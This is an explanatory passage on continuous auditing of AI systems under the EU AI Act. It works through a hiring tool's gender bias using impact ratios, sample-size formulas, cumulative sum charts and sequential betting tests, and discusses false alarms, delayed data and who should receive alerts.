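Continuous auditing began in accounting. Auditors traditionally checked a company's records at intervals, after the transactions. In 1989 researchers proposed building the checks into the company's database, so that auditors would learn of a suspicious transaction almost immediately. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) applied the idea to AI, defining continuous auditing as a nearly real-time electronic system that automatically and continuously checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards.

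They also rated 38 existing tools and frameworks on six criteria, including automation and regular repetition. About half met at most two, and regular repetition was the criterion they met least often. Two years later, *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues, 2024) still described AI audits as manual and mostly one-off.

Continuous auditing for bias depends on statistics much more than the original accounting method did, because bias between groups shows up only across many decisions. The accounting tools were designed around purchase orders and invoices, which can be wrong individually, so they could not be reused without changes.

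The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS says in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* that it played a key role in writing the specification. There is little evidence yet of how well the method works. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) reports a proof-of-concept trial on software that answers questions about medical images, but the trial applied only part of one set of guidelines.

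### One bias requirement through the cycle

Suppose the software company from the earlier examples uses the procedure to check whether its hiring tool disadvantages women at the supermarket. The specification requires companies to cover "avoidance of unwanted bias", but its two worked examples concern leaks of personal data and drift in sales forecasts, so the entries below are invented.

| Step | Entry for the hiring tool |
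|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | Article 10 of the AI Act, and EU equality law |
| Quality dimension | Avoidance of unwanted bias |
| Risk | The tool rejects suitable women more often than suitable men |
| Requirement | Women's selection rate stays close to men's, with a check every week and after every update |
| Metric and threshold | Impact ratio of at least 0.80 |
| Measurement | Count applicants and selections by sex in the supermarket's records |
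| Evidence | Keep the counts for two years |

The company has to justify the threshold, and the people who will rely on the results approve the plan before monitoring starts. Software then collects the counts, compares the ratio with the threshold, writes a report and updates the tool's "conformity status". If the ratio is 0.75, the tool loses that status, someone plans a repair, and the next cycle shows whether the repair worked. In ETSI's forecasting example, the provider has eight days to retrain the model after a measure of drift stays above its limit for three days in a row.

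That example uses the population stability index, which compares the make-up of the data at two dates:

index = the sum, over all categories, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means the data are stable and one above 0.25 means major drift. But an index for everyone together can miss fairness drift. In the first hiring example, the share of group B's applicants with long employment records fell from 50% to 25%, which reduced the impact ratio to 0.75. If the two groups are the same size, the share among all applicants fell only from 50% to 37.5%, which gives an index of 0.06, compared with 0.27 for group B alone. A company that monitored only the combined index would conclude that the data were stable, so it should also calculate the impact ratio.

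*Governance-as-Code* (2026), a design for software that checks generative AI against the AI Act, has a similar gap. It monitors five signs of drift, including changes in outputs and prompts, but none compares groups of people. Its strength is that it sets deadlines. The mildest signs trigger an automatic retest within four hours, more serious ones add a manual review within 48 hours, and a new capability triggers a full reassessment.

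### Who can run it, and what a pass is worth

The specification offers three ways to use the evidence. The provider can review its own reports and record the result, or give them to an outside assessor who decides independently. An accredited certification body can also receive the evidence continuously and keep a "living certificate" up to date, withdrawing it if the system stops meeting the requirements.

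ETSI expects the provider to usually be the organisation under audit, but the supermarket has the hiring records. The specification lets one company's assessment draw automatically on another's results. The software company could use this to retrieve the status of a language model it licenses, and the supermarket could supply its selection rates in the same way. As under the AI Act, the software company would need a contract to require the supermarket to do so.

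Passing an audit under TS 104 008 has little legal weight on its own, because the AI Act does not require the method. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system meets a requirement if it complies with a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. TS 104 008 is not a harmonised standard, although ETSI expects future ones to call for continuous assessment. The audit records could still help a provider show that it is carrying out its post-market monitoring duties.

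An AI agent that accumulates memories may drift without anyone retraining it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act's rules on planned changes do not settle whether a provider can treat such drift as a series of changes planned in advance. Continuous auditing could reveal the drift but would not determine its legal status.

### Why detection takes weeks

Software can recalculate an impact ratio every second, but it still has to wait for people to apply. The number needed in each group is approximately

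n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p and q are the two selection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 40% and 32%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4576 ÷ 0.0064, or about 560 people per group. If 50 men and 50 women apply each week, collecting that many takes more than 11 weeks.

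| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | People needed per group | Weeks at 50 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 80 | 2 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 350 | 7 |
| 40% | 32% | 0.80 | 560 | 11 |
| 40% | 36% | 0.90 | 2,300 | 46 |

Weekly monitoring detects large gaps quickly but may take most of a year to detect small ones, so for small gaps it may be little faster than New York's yearly audit.

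### Why frequent testing produces false alarms

An impatient company might test each week's applicants separately. If the tool is fair and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 52 independent tests is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

The company should expect two or three false alarms a year. With 50 people in each group, a weekly test would detect a real fall in women's selection rate from 40% to 32% only about one week in eight.

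Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, reduces the problem because the tests share data. But over 52 weeks the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 32%. The company could use a much stricter level for every test, the 5% divided by 52, but it would then take longer to detect real gaps.

ETSI's specification requires companies to identify the sources of uncertainty in their measurements but has no rule on false alarms from repeated testing. The omission matters because the status depends on a fixed threshold. If the hiring tool lost its status whenever the weekly impact ratio fell below 0.80, a perfectly fair tool would fail in about 18% of weeks, or nine times a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore the result.

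### Adding up small gaps

A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, combines evidence from successive weeks. To detect a gap of eight percentage points, the company could keep this running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's gap − 4)

The gap is men's selection rate minus women's, in percentage points. Subtracting 4, half the gap the company wants to detect, pulls the total back towards zero when the differences are only chance. A lasting gap pushes it up. Here the company investigates when the total passes 40:

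| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2 | 14 | 6 | 16 | 10 | −2 | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 0 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 24 | 36 | 44 |

None of these weekly gaps would be statistically significant on its own, but the chart raises an alarm in week 8.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. The table compares several rules. Its figures come from standard approximations and cover only alarms about a disadvantage for women. As before, 50 men and 50 women apply each week.

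| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if women's rate falls from 40% to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio below 0.80 in any week | 5–6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Statistically significant gap in any week | 40 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Impact ratio below 0.80 three weeks in a row | 200 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Cumulative sum above 20 | 30 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Cumulative sum above 30 | 80 weeks | 7 weeks |
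| Cumulative sum above 40 | 200 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Cumulative sum above 50 | 480 weeks | 12 weeks |

Waiting for three bad results in a row, as in the forecasting example, produces about as many false alarms as a cumulative sum with a limit of 40 but takes about four weeks longer to detect the fall. The cumulative sum is faster because it accounts for the size of each gap.

The right limit depends on what happens after an alarm. In this example, about four fewer women reach the shortlist for each week of delay. A limit of 20 is reasonable if a false alarm takes only an afternoon of checking records, but the company will want stronger evidence if an alarm means suspending the tool in every store.

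### A test that stays valid whenever someone looks

Even a chart with a high limit will eventually raise a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the auditor looks at the results.

Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the tool favours men. Each round reveals the tool's decisions about one man and one woman, with 1 for selected and 0 for rejected:

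new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

The sceptic has to choose λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the results. If λ is 0.2, the sceptic's money grows by 20% when the tool selects only the man, shrinks by 20% when it selects only the woman, and stays the same when it selects both or neither.

If the selection rates are equal, the sceptic cannot expect to make money, and a theorem called Ville's inequality says the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total after every applicant and conclude that the tool is biased as soon as the total reaches $20. For a different false alarm rate α, the target is 1 ÷ α dollars.

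If the tool selected 40% of men and 32% of women from the start, a sceptic with λ at 0.2 would reach $20 after about 450 pairs on average, or nine weeks. This case is favourable because the bet is in the right direction and close to the best size. Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each result. This takes longer, but the auditor does not have to guess the gap in advance.

The basic test takes longer to detect a gap that appears later. After ten weeks of equal selection rates, a sceptic who kept λ at 0.2 would typically have less than one cent left and would then need about 23 weeks to detect the same gap. An adjustable bet loses less. Chugg and colleagues also extend the method to models and populations that change. A cumulative sum chart avoids the problem because its total never falls below zero. An employer could use the chart to decide when to investigate, then start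 a betting test on new applicants to confirm the result.

With enough data, a test of exact equality will also flag gaps too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues offer a version that tolerates small gaps, and Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, build their test around a limit that a regulator sets. After each decision, the auditor calculates

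evidence of a violation = ln(best fit with a gap above the limit ÷ best fit with a gap within the limit)

Each "best fit" is the highest probability of the observed decisions under any pair of selection rates that meets the condition. The auditor reports a violation for a high value and compliance for a low one. For values in between, the auditor keeps testing until the budget runs out. The cut-offs are rules of thumb, so this test lacks the betting test's exact guarantee.

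Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that tests often ended without a conclusion when a model's gap was close to the limit. The four-fifths rule, which sets the limit at an impact ratio of 0.80, illustrates why. If the true ratio is 0.75, an employer needs about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the selection rates differ, but about 5,600 to have the same chance of showing that the ratio is below 0.80. At 50 people per group a week, reaching 5,600 takes more than two years. The 0.80 threshold is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate a tool than for proving that the tool has failed.

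Comparing how often a model accepts qualified people from each group took more data than comparing selection rates, because the auditor could use only the qualified people. Giving the auditor the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions sometimes reduced the number of cases needed, but helped little when the gap between groups was near the limit.

### When the data arrive late or are missing

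These calculations apply to selection rates. Error rates take longer to measure, and a supermarket that reviews new staff after six months cannot detect a change in error rates before then. It can use selection rates and the mix of applicants in each group as early warnings, then use the staff reviews to check whether the warnings mattered.

Missing answers slow detection too. If a third of applicants don't state their sex, the 11-week wait becomes 17 weeks. A change in who answers can also look like a change in bias, so the employer should track the share of missing answers. Estimating race from names and addresses, as Meta did, fills some gaps but misclassifies some groups more than others.

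Differences are even harder to detect for combinations of characteristics. If only four Black women apply each week and the tool selects them at 32%, compared with 40% for men, detecting the difference takes about 290 Black women applicants, or 73 weeks. Testing many such groups again raises the risk of false alarms, which reaches 40% for at least one false alarm in ten independent tests at the 5% level. Testing fewer groups can miss differences because, as Maghool and Ceravolo point out, the choice of subgroups determines which differences become visible.

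Pooling records across employers helps with small groups. If 20 similar chains used the same version of the tool, the software company could collect records for 290 Black women in less than four weeks and could detect an eight-point gap between men and women within a week. The pooled figures might hide a problem at one chain, so each employer would still need to check its own results.

### Ignored alarms and misleading metrics

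An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it. ETSI requires companies to name an owner for each system, with the authority to allocate resources and decide how to handle risks. But that person may also be responsible for filling vacancies quickly. A stronger rule would suspend the tool automatically after, say, 30 days unless the owner had fixed the problem or recorded a reason for keeping the tool in use.

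Companies can also improve a metric without improving anyone's chances. Suppose the tool shortlists 40 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.63. The employer could add ten women to the shortlist without intending to interview them, and the ratio would rise to 0.88. Measuring interviews and job offers as well would expose this. It also helps if an outsider approves the metrics in advance and can see later changes. The specification already requires companies to keep version-controlled records.

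However, the specification has a loophole that lets a company accept a risk and leave it out of the assessment. The company must still cover bias in some form, but it could accept the risk to a particular group and stop measuring that risk. An auditor should therefore read the list of accepted risks as carefully as the results.

### What it costs a small firm

Collecting evidence automatically saves staff from answering repeated requests for records. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that continuous auditing needs upfront investment, engineers to maintain it, and digital skills that audit teams often lack. The paper concerns some of the world's richest AI companies, so a small employer will find these requirements harder to meet.

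Software can collect some of the audit evidence. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a tool that a developer can add without rewriting the training code. While the model trains, the tool records which data and software the developer used and links the evidence to articles of the AI Act. Someone still has to choose a bias metric and supply the hiring decisions.

For a small firm, lack of data may be a bigger problem than cost. An employer with five applicants from each group a week would need more than two years to detect the fall from 40% to 32%, so weekly calculations would add almost nothing to a yearly audit. It would make more sense for the provider to monitor all its small customers together and spread the cost among them. The provider could also reuse much of the set-up for similar tools, as ETSI suggests.

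### Whether continuous auditing still needs a first audit

In 2026 APRA, Australia's financial regulator, criticised banks, insurers and pension funds for relying on point-in-time methods to check their AI systems. Few had continuous monitoring that could promptly detect problems such as drift and bias. In *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, Brown (2026) agrees with the criticism but rejects the idea that monitoring can replace an independent audit. A monitoring system is also software, and somebody has to check its metrics and thresholds before anyone relies on its reports.

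Brown runs BABL AI, which sells such audits, but ETSI's own procedure supports the argument. The procedure requires approval of the monitoring plan at the start and after significant changes, and an outside assessor must verify or formally accept the plan.

A first audit matters most when monitoring checks only for change, because such monitoring can't detect a bias that was there from the start. Suppose the hiring tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women on its first day, an impact ratio of 0.70. If that gap never changed, a system that compared each week with the first would not flag it, even after years.

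Minkkinen and colleagues had already raised the possibility of an "infinite regress", in which every auditing system needs another to audit it. They recommend keeping auditing systems simple and transparent, which works well for selection rates. An impact ratio takes three divisions, and anyone with the counts can check it in a spreadsheet. Brown's objection is stronger when one AI model evaluates another's text, because the evaluating model may itself be biased.

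An auditor can also test a monitoring system by giving it invented applicants with a known gap and seeing whether it raises an alarm, much as Guidehouse used invented adverts to check Meta's calculations. Brown recommends repeating the first audit on a regular schedule as well as after changes. This is sensible because a new mix of applicants can make an old threshold unsuitable even if the software hasn't changed.

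### Who should receive the alarms

ETSI assigns dashboards and alerts to the system's operator, which here is the deployer, and full documentation to the provider. Assessors receive test results and logs, regulators receive the conformity status and any deviations, and the people affected receive public summaries. For bias in hiring, the following division would match the information to what each organisation can do:

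| Recipient | What it can do | What it should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Stop using the tool the same day | Every alarm |
| Provider | Compare customers and repair the model | Every alarm, with selection rates but no applicants' names |
| Outside auditor | Check how the companies responded | The full log, including dismissed alarms and changed thresholds |
| Regulator | Order a correction | Confirmed gaps, and alarms still unresolved at a deadline |

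The deployer should get the alarm first because it can stop the harm fastest. The provider needs the same alarm because it can tell whether other customers have the problem. If women's selection rate falls at every chain after an update, the update is the likely cause, but if it falls at only one, the provider should ask what that chain has changed.

Regulators should not receive every alarm, because some will be false. If 1,000 employers each monitored a fair tool using a cumulative sum with a limit of 40, together they would produce about five false alarms a week. Raising an alarm whenever the weekly impact ratio fell below 0.80 would produce about 180 a week.

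An alarm could trigger the deployer's duty under the AI Act to stop using the tool and notify the authority. If the first response is left to companies, a company that wants to avoid this duty could set its limit so high that an alarm would almost never occur. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the smallest gap the monitoring must detect and the longest acceptable average delay in detecting it. Companies would then choose a method that meets both conditions.
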